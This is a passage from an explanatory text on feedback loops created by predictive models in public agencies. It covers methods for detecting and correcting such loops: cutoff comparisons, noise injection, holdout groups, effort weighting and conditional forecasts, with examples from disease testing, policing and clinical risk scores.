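Narayanan and Kalyanam used this design to study the position of advertisements on a search page. *Performative Power* (2022) reports their finding that an ad in the first slot got 0.0048 more clicks per showing than in the second, an increase of 21 percent. *How does course recommendation impact student outcomes?* (2025) reports that students with higher placement scores got better grades in a first-year writing course, but neither their grades nor their chance of passing jumped at the cutoff for a remedial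 recommendation. An analyst who simply compared high and low scorers might have attributed the difference in grades to the recommendation. The null result applies only to students near the cutoff, and it doesn't rule out an effect too small to detect in the sample.

A comparison at the cutoff also misses any effect the rule has on everyone. *Evaluating Threshold Policies in Randomized Threshold Designs* (2026) examines a school scholarship awarded by test score. Among sixth-grade students, getting the scholarship had a positive effect, but the incentives created by the threshold had a sizable negative effect. Students just above and just below the cutoff faced the same incentives, so comparing them would show only the scholarship's benefit. Similarly, in the reporting path, if hospitals on both sides of a cutoff inflate their counts to try to get more of a drug, the counts will not jump at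 the cutoff.

Repeated forecasts can also bias estimates of an alert's effect. Hospitals often recalculate a patient's risk many times and send an alert whenever the score crosses a threshold. An evaluator may then compare patients whose highest scores fell just above and just below the threshold. The highest score shows who had an alert, but an early alert changes the patient's care and therefore the later scores. *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Hait, 2026) gives an example in which alerts lower the risk of a bad outcome by four percentage points, but this comparison shows a one-point increase.

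In that example, alerts raise some later scores and lower others by the same amount, so the number of patients does not jump at the threshold and the usual check for manipulation finds nothing. Examining only scores closer to the threshold does not help either. The check is more useful if alerts can move scores in only one direction, because the size of the jump then sets an upper limit on the bias. For a yes-or-no outcome, if the number of patients jumps by 5 percent of the number just above the threshold, the bias is at most five percentage points.

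Hait shows that using each patient's first score gives the right answer, provided that early and late treatment work equally well. The evaluator divides the jump in outcomes by the jump in the share of patients treated, because some patients who start below the threshold get an alert later. An analyst studying the test kits should likewise use each district's first forecast of the season, not its highest.

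A staggered rollout offers another comparison. Suppose the department starts sending kits to some districts in March and to the rest in June. Between those dates, average recorded cases rise from 40 to 80 in the March districts and from 40 to 50 in the others. The estimated effect is 30 cases, the difference between the two increases.

This assumes that the groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. The assumption fails if the department began where it expected the fastest growth, so the analyst should check whether the two groups moved together before March. Effects that cross district borders also bias the estimate. If a fever clinic in a March district draws patients from a June district, the June district's count falls and the estimated effect of the kits will be too large. If some of the March kits end up in June districts, the estimate will be too small, and the analyst could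 miss a real effect.

### Learning from stored forecasts

An agency that keeps its forecasts could let others compare them with later outcomes. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, asked when a model can learn the effect of a forecast by using the stored forecast as one of its inputs. The target is

M(x, ŷ) = average outcome for cases with features x if the agency issues forecast ŷ

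A forecast's effect is hard to measure because most models always give the same forecast for the same features. If the health department forecasts 80 cases for every district like the north, there are no records of what happens in such a district after a forecast of 60. Either the features or the forecast could explain the outcome, and no amount of such data would separate their effects. In a simulation based on census data, adding the stored forecast as an input in this situation made predictions of outcomes under a new model worse.

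The effect can be identified if the forecasts contain some randomness. An agency may already add random noise to its published figures to protect people's privacy, and that noise then serves as an experiment. In the simulations, even a little noise was enough to identify the effect with 200,000 cases.

Forecasts that come in levels, such as "high" and "low", can also work, for the same reason a cutoff does. To predict what would happen far from the boundaries between levels, the analyst has to assume that the forecast has the same effect whatever the features are.

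A third test is possible when the forecasting formula is more complicated than the process it describes. Suppose infections rise in a straight line with a district's population density, but the department's formula also uses the square of the density. Any curve in the recorded cases must then come from reactions to the forecast. This test works only if the analyst knows that the underlying relationship is straight. If it is curved, the analyst will wrongly attribute that curve to the forecast.

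Even a fixed rule can create useful variation if it depends on the past. *Causal Inference out of Control* (Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) studies a platform that bases each action on its users' latest behavior and its own previous action. The paper shows that the platform's effect on users is identifiable if outside events disturb users' behavior in two successive periods and the platform responds to the disturbances. A disturbance in only one period is generally not enough.

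Suppose the department allocates kits by the average of the past two weeks' cases. Two districts both record 60 cases this week, but last week one had 40 and the other 80, so the second gets more kits. If last week's cases affect next week's only through the kits, any later difference in cases comes from the kits. Cheng and colleagues argue that this kind of assumption is reasonable for digital platforms. It is doubtful in an epidemic, where a district that went from 40 to 60 cases probably has a growing outbreak and one that went from 80 to 60 a shrinking one. Comparing only districts with the same counts in both weeks would not solve the problem, because they would all get the same number of kits.

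These methods require the forecasts, and some also require a record of what people did in response. Wisconsin gave schools dropout risk scores for students in grades 6 to 9 from 2012 to 2023. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), nobody systematically recorded what the schools did with the scores. Researchers might still be able to use stored scores to test whether the program changed graduation rates, but they couldn't tell from the scores which response was responsible.

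The method of Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang has two larger limits for loops between agencies. It assumes that a forecast for one person or district does not affect another's outcome, and that forecasts change outcomes but not features. Test kits can break both assumptions, since this week's inflated counts are an input to next week's forecast.

### Adding noise to a live forecast

An agency willing to alter its forecasts slightly can avoid most of these assumptions. Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013), in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, define feedback as the difference between a model's next prediction and the one it would have made if it had never published anything. Nobody can observe the second prediction, so they proposed an experiment:

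1. In each period, the agency calculates its forecast ŷ for every case as usual.
2. It draws a small random number ν (nu) for each case, with an average of zero, and publishes ŷ + ν.
3. In the next period, it calculates new forecasts from the new data.
4. It fits a straight line that predicts the new forecasts from the old noise.

The slope of the line is the estimate of feedback:

β = covariance of the next forecast and the noise / variance of the noise

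An agency can measure the strength of the loop, β, by adding random noise to its published forecast and checking how much the next forecast changes. If adding ten cases raises the next forecast by three, β is 0.3. The noise is unrelated to outbreaks, seasons or late reports, so it can affect the next forecast only through people's reactions to the published figure. The agency cannot estimate β from ordinary forecasts alone. Outbreaks last longer than a week, so this week's forecast predicts next week's well even without feedback.

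The agency does not need to know what those reactions are. Wager and colleagues designed the test for companies where many models feed one another and no engineer can list all the connections. A positive slope means the feedback is reinforcing, a negative slope means it is balancing, and a slope near zero means that noise of this size had no detectable effect within one period.

A slope near zero does not always mean that there is no loop. If the department sends kits only to the top-ranked district, a little noise will seldom change the ranking. The slope could then be close to zero even though moving from second place to first would double a district's recorded cases. Wager and colleagues also give a version for curved responses and jumps. It estimates the usual next forecast for each current one, then fits the remainder to the published figure. The analyst must specify in advance where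 a jump might be. This version also cannot detect a boost that is the same for every forecast, because it works only from differences.

### How many observations the noise test needs

With independent observations, the standard error of the slope is approximately

standard error = s / (σ × √n)

Here s is the natural spread (standard deviation) of the next forecasts, σ is the spread of the noise and n is the number of observations. Suppose s is 10 cases, σ is 1 case and the agency wants a standard error of 0.05. Then √n must be 10/0.05, or 200, so the agency needs 40,000 observations. A city that makes weekly forecasts for 50 districts would take more than 15 years to collect them.

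Much of the natural spread is predictable, however. A district with a high forecast this week will probably have a high one next week, so the analyst can predict next week's forecast from this week's and subtract the prediction from the actual value. If this cuts the spread from 10 to 4, √n falls to 80 and the agency needs only 6,400 observations, or 128 weeks of data from the 50 districts. Doubling the noise as well would cut the required observations to 1,600.

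A standard error of 0.05 gives a margin of about 0.1 on either side of the estimate. The test would almost certainly detect a true slope of 0.3, but it would miss a slope of 0.1 about half the time.

Wager and colleagues warn that correlated observations need more care. Neighboring districts share outbreaks, and one week resembles the next. If every district gets a new random number every week, this shared variation largely cancels out of the slope. It no longer cancels if the noise is shared too, perhaps because the department delivers kits to blocks of districts or keeps the same allocation for a month. The required number of observations then grows by a factor of roughly

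1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of observations that share one random number and r is the correlation between their errors. With ten districts to a block and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7, and 6,400 observations become about 23,700. An analyst who ignored this would report a standard error about half its true size and could announce a loop that does not exist.

The paper's pilot study used a search engine's classifier. The engineers were about to connect it more closely to other predictive systems and worried that this would create harmful loops. Wager and colleagues ran the pilot on about 100,000 records from old logs rather than in a live trial. They used half the records to fit the classifier and added artificial feedback to the other half over five simulated periods. The noise had a spread of 0.1 on the classifier's internal scale.

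The artificial feedback followed rules such as increasing a feature by a random amount when it was already high and the published prediction was positive. These rules broke the method's assumption that feedback depends only on the prediction, but the estimate still recovered the general shape of the feedback. The pilot therefore suggests that the test can work with realistic data and a partly wrong model. It provides no evidence of a real loop in the search engine.

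A more forceful test replaces some of the model's predictions with fixed ones. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, divide cases into groups by one feature, give every case in a group the same prediction, and swap the groups' predictions after a set number of cases. If cases of a certain kind become more common whenever they get a particular prediction, that prediction is probably attracting them. Ordinary drift detectors can find such a change but can't show that the predictions caused it.

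In simulations with 100,000 cases each, this test missed weak loops when the swaps came too quickly for an effect to build up. In some settings, it also gave false alarms in up to 20 percent of runs, although Gower-Winter and colleagues had set the significance threshold at 1 percent. A positive result from one run would therefore need repeating.

### Following the noise into another agency's data

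Wager and colleagues measure a model's effect on its own later predictions. Their test can be extended to two agencies, although they did not propose or try this. The health department adds a random number to each forecast and gives the hospital network a list of these numbers with their districts and dates. The network fits a line that predicts its own later case counts from the numbers. The slope estimates how many extra cases the network records for each case added to the department's forecast.

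The department does not have to share its model or data, and the network cannot infer either from the random numbers alone. The same sample-size formula applies, but s is now the spread of the network's counts after the network subtracts what it could have predicted. A clear slope establishes a spillover, but the network still needs testing records or a comparison series to determine which path the effect took.

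To test for a full loop, the network adds noise to its own forecasts in the same way, and the department looks for that noise in its own data. Multiplying the two slopes gives the loop gain for one trip through both agencies. If each slope is 0.4 with a standard error of 0.05, the gain is 0.16, with a standard error of about 0.03. If one slope is zero, the influence runs in one direction only.

The department could also find signs of a loop without knowing that the network exists, by checking its own forecasts two rounds after adding the noise. In the earlier two-agency example, where each agency's effect was 0.3 on itself and c on the other, the slope after one round is 0.3 regardless of the network. After two rounds it is 0.3² + c², which is 0.09 if there is no cross-effect and 0.25 if c is 0.4. An unexpectedly large slope after two rounds suggests that the department's influence is coming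 back through something outside it. Kits that last for two weeks would also increase this slope, so the result is a reason to look for another agency but doesn't prove that there is one.

### Random predictions before deployment

All these tests find a loop after it has begun. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) proposes a test that an agency can run while it is still collecting data, before it builds its model. The agency gives each case one of two predictions at random, acts on the prediction, and compares the outcomes of the two groups. Because the groups are random, a difference larger than chance would explain shows that predictions affect outcomes.

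If the outcome occurs at rate a after one prediction and rate b after the other, their estimate of the number of cases needed in each group is

N = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

The 3.84 in the formula is the cutoff for statistical significance at the 5 percent level. The formula sets the expected test result at this cutoff, so a sample of the size it gives would detect the effect only about half the time. An agency that wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect needs about twice as many cases.

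| Outcome rates after the two predictions | Cases per group by the formula | Cases per group for an 80 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 30% | 140 | 290 |
| 20% and 25% | 540 | 1,100 |
| 20% and 21% | 12,500 | 25,600 |

Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for effects too small to detect with the number of cases an agency can use. In their simulations, ten cases per group were enough when the predictions had very different effects, but 10,000 were too few when the effects were almost the same.

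They also applied the test to records from the Japanese fashion site ZOZOTOWN, which had placed some recommended items on the left, center or right of the page at random. They treated the placement as the prediction and a click as the outcome. In the full data, the test detected an effect of placement on clicks in the men's section (p = 0.014) but not in the women's (p = 0.87). The men's effect was so small that the test detected it in only 52 percent of random samples of 100,000 records. With samples of 10,000, it did so in 9 percent, not far above the 5 percent false alarm rate that the test allows.

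A null result can also mean that opposite effects cancelled out. If a "high risk" prediction helps older patients and harms younger ones, the average outcome may not change, so the method can miss both effects because it compares only averages.

For a loop between agencies, the test can show that the health department's predictions would change the network's data if the network shares its records, but it comes too early to show how the network will respond after it retrains. The department may also have to randomize whole districts, because people in the same district share the kits, and a city with 50 districts doesn't have enough to put the required 290 in each group.

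### Noise in decisions about people

Randomizing a forecast can change what happens to the person it is about. In medicine, a random prediction could steer a patient who might recover toward end-of-life care. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang note that randomizing credit scores would mean charging applicants random interest rates, which lending regulations do not currently allow.

Small noise is safer, but it can still change decisions near a cutoff. Suppose forecasts have a spread of 10, the noise has a spread of 1, and an agency helps everyone whose forecast is above average. The noise would change the decision in about 3 percent of cases, or roughly 200 of the 6,400 in the earlier calculation. About half of those people would lose help they would otherwise have received.

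The harm from adding noise to a forecast depends on what the forecast is used for. Moving a few test kits between similar districts is easier to justify than changing a defendant's risk score before a bail hearing. An agency can keep the noise within a fixed range, which Wager and colleagues suggest when large errors are harmful. It can also add noise only in cases where its experts have no strong preference, although the result will then apply only to such cases. If noise in the department's forecast reaches the network, it will also affect the network's patients, so an ethics review should cover both agencies.

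Refusing to experiment is also risky, because the agency then exposes everyone to a feedback effect of unknown size. Gower-Winter and Krempl argue that if an effect is too subtle to detect without many interventions, and those interventions are costly or unethical, it may be wrong to deploy a model there unless some other method can detect the effect. Few of the systems described in earlier sections would meet this standard.

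### Small effects and long delays

Small effects that add up across many agencies are hard to detect. Suppose each of 25 agencies raises every other agency's data by 0.05 cases for each case it forecasts, and none affects its own data. Errors would grow by 20 percent a round, because each agency is affected by 24 others. But a noise test between any two agencies, with a standard error of 0.05, would detect the effect only about one time in six. Nearly all the agencies could truthfully report that they had tested for a loop with most of the others and found nothing. If all 25 added noise at the same time and pooled their results, they could estimate the total effect much more precisely.

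An agency should therefore report a range for the loop's strength instead of a yes or no. A slope of 0.05, plus or minus 0.1, is compatible with no feedback and with a moderate amount. In the two-agency example, the forecasts settled when the cross-effect was 0.65 and diverged when it was 0.8. An estimate of 0.7, plus or minus 0.1, is compatible with either outcome.

Delays make every test weaker. Lenders may wait months to learn whether a borrower defaults, as Leest and colleagues note, and a patrol forecast may take years to reach a court's training data. An analyst who doesn't know the delay can look for the noise after one week, two weeks and so on. But if there is no loop, 20 checks at the 5 percent level will produce one false alarm on average, so the analyst needs a stricter threshold for each check.

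Infrequent retraining also weakens the signal. If the hospital network retrains once a year on a year of weekly data, noise added in a single week affects about one fifty-second of what the new model learns. The department could keep each district's noise the same all year, but 50 districts would then provide only 50 observations a year. With a natural spread of 4 and noise of 1, the standard error after one year would be about 0.57, too large to tell a harmless loop from a runaway one. Reducing it to 0.05 would take more than a century of data.

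## Correcting the data and the model

An agency that has found a feedback loop still has to choose a correction. A correction meant for one path can add an error on another, as in the test kit example.

### Weighting records by search effort

Suppose police make 100 patrols, 90 in area A and 10 in area B, and find a crime on one patrol in five in both areas. They record 18 crimes in A and 2 in B, so a model trained on these counts would estimate that A has nine times as much crime. *Inverse-effort weighting* divides each count by the area's share of the patrols. Both 18/0.9 and 2/0.1 equal 20, the number of crimes police would expect to find in either area if they sent all 100 patrols there. Survey statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, after a 1952 paper on samples in which some people are more likely to be selected than others.

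Ensign and colleagues reach the same balance by discarding records. Their filter keeps each record with a probability equal to the share of patrols that went to the other area. It keeps a record from A with probability 0.1 and one from B with probability 0.9, which leaves an average of 1.8 records in each area. In their urn model, an officer who finds a crime draws a second ball and adds a new ball only if the two drawn balls differ in color. Each area then gains balls at a rate equal to its crime rate times the share of red balls times the share of black balls. The two shares cancel out of the ratio between the areas, so the urn moves toward the true ratio of crime rates instead of sending every patrol to one area.

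The filter changes only the data that enter a model, so a police department could use it with commercial software that it cannot inspect. Ensign and colleagues tried it on PredPol in their Oakland simulations, using the forecasts to estimate how likely each region was to get a patrol. The filtered forecasts were noisy but fluctuated around the true split, while the unfiltered ones had not settled there. The filter also worked when the data included residents' reports. It did not change those reports, because residents can report a crime no matter where the patrols are.

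The filter's drawback is that it discards data, an average of 16.4 of the 20 records in the example. Weighting keeps all the records but requires software that accepts weighted records.

Neither method can add information that the patrols did not collect. Ten patrols in B find two crimes on average, but about one time in nine they find none, which gives an estimate of 0. About one time in eight they find four or more, which gives an estimate of at least 40. The typical error is about 13 crimes in B, compared with 4 in A. If no patrol goes to B at all, the calculation becomes 0/0, and the filter has no records to keep. The department can prevent this by sending a few patrols to areas chosen at random, including areas with low forecasts, though those patrols will probably find fewer crimes.

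Both methods also assume that discoveries rise in proportion to patrols. If the ninetieth patrol in A finds less than the first, dividing by 0.9 will make A look safer than it is. Ensign and colleagues warn that their solution may fail when discoveries don't track true crime rates. For disease tests, it would be better to divide by the formula for diminishing returns that Besserve and colleagues fitted than by the number of tests.

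A court or hospital that receives only the counts of 18 and 2 cannot apply either method. The police would record the same counts if they made 90 and 10 patrols in areas with equal crime, or 50 patrols in each when A had nine times as much crime. The learning agency can distinguish these cases only with the police department's deployment logs, so it needs an agreement that gives it access to them.

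### Anchoring disease counts with a random sample

Deployment logs don't show how likely an infected person was to get tested, because that depends partly on symptoms, worry and distance from a test site. An agency has to estimate that likelihood, and running more ordinary tests doesn't help much.

Dempsey (2020), in *Statistical Paradoxes in Coronavirus Case-Counts*, considered the 95,879 tests that Indiana did in late April 2020, when about 1.8 percent of residents were infected. Suppose infected people were 1.5 times as likely as others to get a test. The share of positive tests would then approach 2.7 percent, however many tests the state ran. This error of 0.9 percentage points is about the same as the typical error in a random sample of 230 people. After allowing for false test results, Dempsey estimated that the 95,879 tests measured the infection rate only as accurately as a random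 sample of 168 people would. If infected people were only 1.2 times as likely to get a test, the equivalent sample would be about 1,000.

A small random sample can be used to correct the results of a much larger number of ordinary tests. In the formula from the section on disease testing, w is how many times more likely an infected person is to get a test than an uninfected person. If a random sample shows that 2 percent of residents are infected while 6 percent of ordinary tests are positive, w is about 3.1. If 9 percent of ordinary tests are positive the next week and w has not changed, the formula gives an infection level of 3.1 percent, without another random sample.

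In the simulations in *Confidence in the dynamic spread of epidemics under biased sampling conditions*, 1,000 random tests and 1,000 ordinary ones were enough to estimate a bias factor of 10 with a typical error of about 1.4 or less. Laboratories also have to report negative tests, because nobody can calculate the share of positive tests without them.

The random sample must be large enough, however. If 2 percent of residents are infected, a sample of 1,000 contains 20 infected people on average but could easily contain 11 or 29, which would put w anywhere from 2.1 to 5.7. The estimate also goes out of date when the health department moves its test kits, because that changes who gets tested. The hospital network would therefore need a new random sample after each large change in allocation.

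Dempsey's own method uses the random sample to find out which kinds of people get tested. Suppose 10 percent of residents have symptoms, but 60 percent of people tested do. Of 10,000 tests, 6,000 go to people with symptoms, and 20 percent of those are positive. The other 4,000 go to people without symptoms, and 1 percent of those are positive. Overall, 12.4 percent of tests are positive. Weighting each group by its true share of the population (0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 1) gives an estimated infection level of 2.9 percent.

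This works only if, among people with the same symptoms, infected people are no more likely to get tested than uninfected people. Test sites must also record the symptoms of everyone they test, and Dempsey notes that many states collected little beyond age, gender, race and ethnicity. If the recorded characteristics don't explain who gets tested, weighting can make the estimate worse, because it gives a few people a large influence without removing the bias.

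Dempsey therefore combines the weights with an epidemic model fitted to deaths. The combined estimate starts with the model's forecast and adds a weighted average of the forecast's errors among people who were tested. With enough data, the estimate is correct if either the weights or the epidemic model is correct, but it can be wrong if both are wrong.

#### Combining deaths, tests and surveys

Few American states conducted random surveys in 2020. Irons and Raftery (2021), in *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Infections from Deaths, Confirmed Cases, Tests, and Random Surveys*, used surveys from just two, Indiana and Ohio, to estimate infections in every state. Their model links the unknown number of daily infections to three kinds of data:

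- **Deaths:** The expected number of deaths is the number of earlier infections times the infection fatality rate, spread over a delay that averages 23 days.
- **Random surveys:** Deaths alone cannot distinguish many mild infections from a few deadly ones. The Indiana survey measured infections directly, which let the model estimate the state's fatality rate at about 0.7 percent.
- **Cases and tests:** In both states, the share of infections that testing had found grew roughly with the square root of the number of tests per resident. The model assumes that the same pattern holds in states without a survey.

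The model estimates that Indiana had 272,000 infections by May 1, 2020, when the state had confirmed 18,630 cases, a ratio of 14.6 infections per confirmed case. By January 2021 the cumulative ratio had fallen to 2.6, so a fixed correction factor would have failed in Indiana, as it would have in Osaka.

A random survey loses much of its value when few people take part. About 23 percent of the people invited to the first round of the Indiana survey took part, but fewer than 8 percent did in later rounds, and Irons and Raftery left those rounds out. They also excluded a Connecticut survey with a 7.8 percent response rate, which found antibodies in 4.0 percent of people, about half the share their model implied. The low response is a good reason to distrust that survey, but excluding it also removed one of the few independent checks on the model. If infected people are 1.5 times as likely to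 accept an invitation, a survey has the same bias as the ordinary tests in Dempsey's calculation.

The model also assumes a single fatality rate for each state over the whole period. If hospital forecasts led to better treatment and fewer deaths, the model would underestimate infections. A method meant to correct the detection path can therefore be biased by the outcome path.

### Predicting risk under a stated treatment

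On the outcome path, the donor in the earlier drought example needs to estimate each district's risk of severe hunger both without aid (50 percent) and with it (20 percent). These estimates require a record of who received help, but that record is not enough on its own.

Suppose 100 patients all have a risk score of 50 percent. Half are frail and have a 70 percent risk, and the others have a 30 percent risk. Doctors can see who is frail, so they treat those patients. Only 30 percent of the untreated patients fall ill, so a model fitted to them would underestimate the whole group's untreated risk. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, warn against using untreated patients who received a score as a substitute for patients without one. They add that even a complete treatment record rarely shows how much a decision depended on the score.

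*Prediction under intervention* means forecasting a person's risk under a stated treatment. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of doing this, using the records of 4 million people in the United Kingdom. It gives the example of Jane, an invented 65-year-old patient with diabetes and a systolic blood pressure of 140. An ordinary model puts her ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease at 15.3 percent without blood pressure drugs and 17.7 percent with them. The drugs look harmful because people who take them tend to be at higher risk already.

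A common repair fixes the drugs' effect at the value found in clinical trials. Jane's estimated risk is then 17.3 percent without the drugs and 12.8 percent with them. Suppose she starts taking them and her blood pressure falls to 120. At her next visit, her estimated risk on treatment drops to 11.1 percent. The drugs work by lowering blood pressure, so the model counts much of their benefit twice, once as the effect of the drugs and again as the effect of her lower blood pressure.

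Sperrin and colleagues' *two-component model* avoids this. The first component, an ordinary prediction model, estimates Jane's risk at her first visit, assuming that her current treatment continues. The second adjusts this estimate for later changes in blood pressure, weight and cholesterol, using effects taken from outside studies. Jane's initial risk is 16.9 percent. Each extra point of blood pressure multiplies the rate of disease by 1.025, so a fall of 20 points divides the rate by 1.025²⁰, or about 1.64, and lowers her risk to 10.7 percent. The model always measures changes from the first visit, so it counts each benefit only once. The average gap between its predictions and the expected rates was 0.1 percentage points, compared with 0.5 for a simpler model that fixed the effects of all three risk factors at their outside values.

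These accuracy figures are partly circular, because the main tests assumed that the outside estimates were correct. A test without that assumption suggested that the two-component model was poorly calibrated. However, that test had a small effective sample and produced treatment effects in the wrong direction, so it is inconclusive.

The model also needs the measurements from the first visit, which a second hospital may not have, and it assumes that treatment caused every later change in a risk factor. A food aid agency would also need reliable estimates of how much a given delivery reduces hunger.

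### Leaving a group without the score

A *holdout group* is a set of people for whom nobody calculates a score. They can receive the same treatments as everyone else, but their doctors make decisions without using the model. Developers train the next model only on this group's records, which avoids the bias that comes from naive updating.

If the holdout group is too small, the next model will be inaccurate. If it is too large, many people go without a useful score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues express this as

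total cost = k₁ × n + k₂(n) × (N − n)

Here N is the total number of people and n is the number in the holdout group. k₁ is the average cost per person without a score, and k₂(n) is the average cost per person with a score trained on n people.

Suppose N is 10,000 and the aim is to minimize the number of people who have a heart attack. Without a score, 10 percent have one. With a perfect score, 8 percent would, and with a score trained on n people, the share would be 0.08 + 2/n. A holdout group of 100 produces a score so poor that the total is 1,000 heart attacks, the same as with no score. A group of 1,000 gives the lowest total, 838, and a group of 5,000 gives 902.

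Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that holdout groups are especially useful in large populations if true risks keep changing. With well-chosen group sizes and update times, the loss from imperfect scores grows in proportion to N^(2/3), where N is the population size. If a hospital never updates its score or updates it naively, the loss grows at least in proportion to N. In a population 1,000 times as large, the loss would therefore be about 100 times as great with holdout groups and at least 1,000 times as great without them. The proof assumes that more accurate scores lead to better outcomes, which was not true in the earlier radiotherapy example.

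#### The ethical objection

In the example, about 100 of the 1,000 people in the holdout group have heart attacks, compared with 82 if they had received the new score. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, explain that this is troubling because a doctor with access to a useful score would normally have a duty to consider it. The holdout group prevents the doctor from doing so, mainly for the benefit of other patients.

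Asking for consent respects patients' choices, but volunteers usually differ from other patients, so the new model may be less accurate for groups that rarely volunteer. Choosing patients at random without asking them gives the most representative data. Choosing whole hospitals or regions at random lets each doctor treat all patients alike and keeps doctors from applying what they learned from the score to holdout patients. But the quality of care then depends on where people live, and a few hospitals may not represent the country. Chislett and colleagues add that even consent may not justify a holdout group that could cause serious harm.

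Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that refusing to use a holdout group can do more harm than using one, because every patient then receives a less accurate score. They accept that a holdout group is impossible if leaving even one person without a score would be unacceptable. Their argument is convincing for tooth decay, one of their examples, because going without a score for a while does little damage. It is much weaker for famine, where a district without a forecast might receive no aid.

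A holdout group also removes the influence of only one model's forecasts. If a hospital withholds its kidney-injury score from a patient, doctors may still act on another model's warning that the patient could die. The patient's record then doesn't show what happens without forecasts. An outside agency can use the holdout group only if the records identify who was in it.

### Forecasts that depend on the action taken

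A *conditional forecast* gives a separate prediction for each possible action. In the earlier epidemic example, one prediction is for a government that acts and the other is for a government that does not. Once both predictions are correct, retraining leaves them unchanged.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* shows that if an analyst knows only the causal graph, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist only if the forecast provides no further information about the outcome once the action is known.

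Suppose a famine warning also prompts traders to hold back grain. Two districts with the same aid can then have different levels of hunger because their forecasts differed, so the prediction has to condition on traders' stocks as well as aid. An unrecorded shared cause creates a similar problem. Fighting might close roads, which blocks aid and increases hunger. Districts that received no aid despite a severe forecast would then often be the ones with closed roads, and they would be hungrier than other districts without aid.

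Even if correct forecasts exist, an ordinary accuracy score can reward dishonest ones. Suppose an agency chooses whichever of two job-training programs has the higher forecast success rate, and the true rates are 50 percent and 25 percent. An honest forecaster has an expected squared error of 0.25, because a 50 percent chance is hard to predict. A dishonest forecaster can put the better program's rate at 20 percent and report the other's honestly. The agency then picks the worse program, and the forecaster's expected error falls to 0.19. The agency doesn't discover the lie because it never tries the better program.

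The paper proves that ordinary scoring rules cannot prevent this problem in general and offers two solutions. One is to pay the forecaster mainly for the agency's results. In the example, the agency could pay one point for each success, plus an accuracy bonus of at most 0.2 points. The honest forecaster would then expect 0.65 points and the dishonest one 0.41. This works if the agency always chooses the action that looks best for its stated goal and the bonus is smaller than the difference in value between the actions.

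The other solution removes unavoidable uncertainty from the score. For each action, the agency compares the forecast f with the observed share of successes p in n cases:

estimated error = (p − f)² − p(1 − p)/(n − 1)

A correct forecast averages zero on this measure whether the outcome is easy or hard to predict, so the forecaster gains nothing by steering the agency toward a predictable program. But the forecaster still faces no penalty for the lie about the untried program. If the agency chose between the programs at random, it would expose the lie but sometimes choose the worse program.

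### What slower retraining can and cannot fix

Partial retraining leaves the data alone and changes only how far the model moves each time. Suppose full retraining multiplies an error by g in each round. If the agency moves only a fraction s of the way toward the new best fit, the multiplier becomes

1 − s × (1 − g)

In the earlier hospital example, g was −0.6, so the risk scores swung back and forth before they settled. Moving only halfway to the retrained score each time gives 50, 35, 32 and then about 31 percent, without the swings. If doctors responded so strongly that g was −1.5, the scores would not settle under full retraining, but they would if each update moved halfway, because the multiplier would then be −0.25.

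The hospital's scores settle at 31 percent, well below the patient's untreated risk, no matter how slowly it retrains. The two agencies would also reach the same inflated figure of 333 cases each at any speed.

Partial retraining also delays the response to real change. If infections double and an agency's forecast closes a tenth of the remaining gap each week, it will reflect only 41 percent of the increase after five weeks. Retraining fully but less often also delays the response, without the damping, because each step is still full size.

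*The Reflexivity Threshold* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) shows how far any retraining rule can be trusted when many agencies affect one another. It extends the spectral-radius test for linear loops to other models, if their losses are smooth and curved enough. Its *reflexivity matrix* lists how much each agency's model can shift another agency's best fit.

With more agencies, the spectral radius test can be much less strict than the test based on ρ. Suppose four agencies form a ring in which each affects only the next, with an effect of 0.6. Then ρ is √(4 × 0.6²), or 1.2, which is too large to guarantee that the models settle. They do settle, because the spectral radius is 0.6.

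When the spectral radius is above 1, Mahrous and Di Pietro construct cases in which every learning rule that uses only an agency's own information keeps accumulating losses for a number of rounds roughly proportional to 1/(radius − 1). Partial retraining is one of these rules, so no step size works for every system above the threshold. These are worst cases, though. The hospital with a g of −1.5 is also above the threshold, and moving halfway still makes its scores settle.

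An agency can also cut the loop by no longer using the field that its neighbor's forecasts change. If each effect in the four-agency ring were 1.2, errors would grow by 20 percent every round. After the cut, an error could still grow by a factor of 1.2³, or about 1.7, as it passed along the other three links, but it would then die out. The agency that cut the loop would lose whatever useful information the field contained.

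### Matching the remedy to the path

The remedies for the reporting and copying paths are independent records and known sources, as described earlier. An agency whose data are affected through several paths may need several remedies at once.

| Path | Remedy | Data needed | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Weight or filter records by search effort | Deployment logs for every area | Gives no estimate where nobody searched |
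| Detection | Anchor case counts with a random sample | A random survey, and both positive and negative test results | Few people respond, or testing changes after the survey |
| Outcome | Predict risk under a stated treatment | Treatment records and reliable estimates of treatment effects | The estimated effects are wrong for this population |
| Outcome | Keep a holdout group | Records that identify people without a score | May harm the group, and other models can still affect it |
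| Outcome | Make forecasts conditional on the action | The action taken in each case, and outcomes under each action | The forecast also affects the outcome in other ways |
| Reporting | Check reports against an independent record | A record that the reporter cannot alter | No such record exists, or it covers only some cases |
| Copying | Remove copied values or count them once | The source of every value | Nobody recorded the sources |
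| Any balancing loop | Retrain partially | The agency's own data | Settles at the same biased point |
| Any loop | Stop using the affected field | Knowledge of which field carries the effect | Loses useful information |

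## Agreeing between agencies on what to share and who answers for it

Most of these tests and corrections need information that another agency holds. The hospital network cannot weight case counts by search effort unless it knows where the test kits went, and only the health department has the delivery log. The department has little reason to share the log, because its kits found more infected people and the network pays for the misplaced beds. The network sees only a rise in cases, so it does not know to ask the department for the log.

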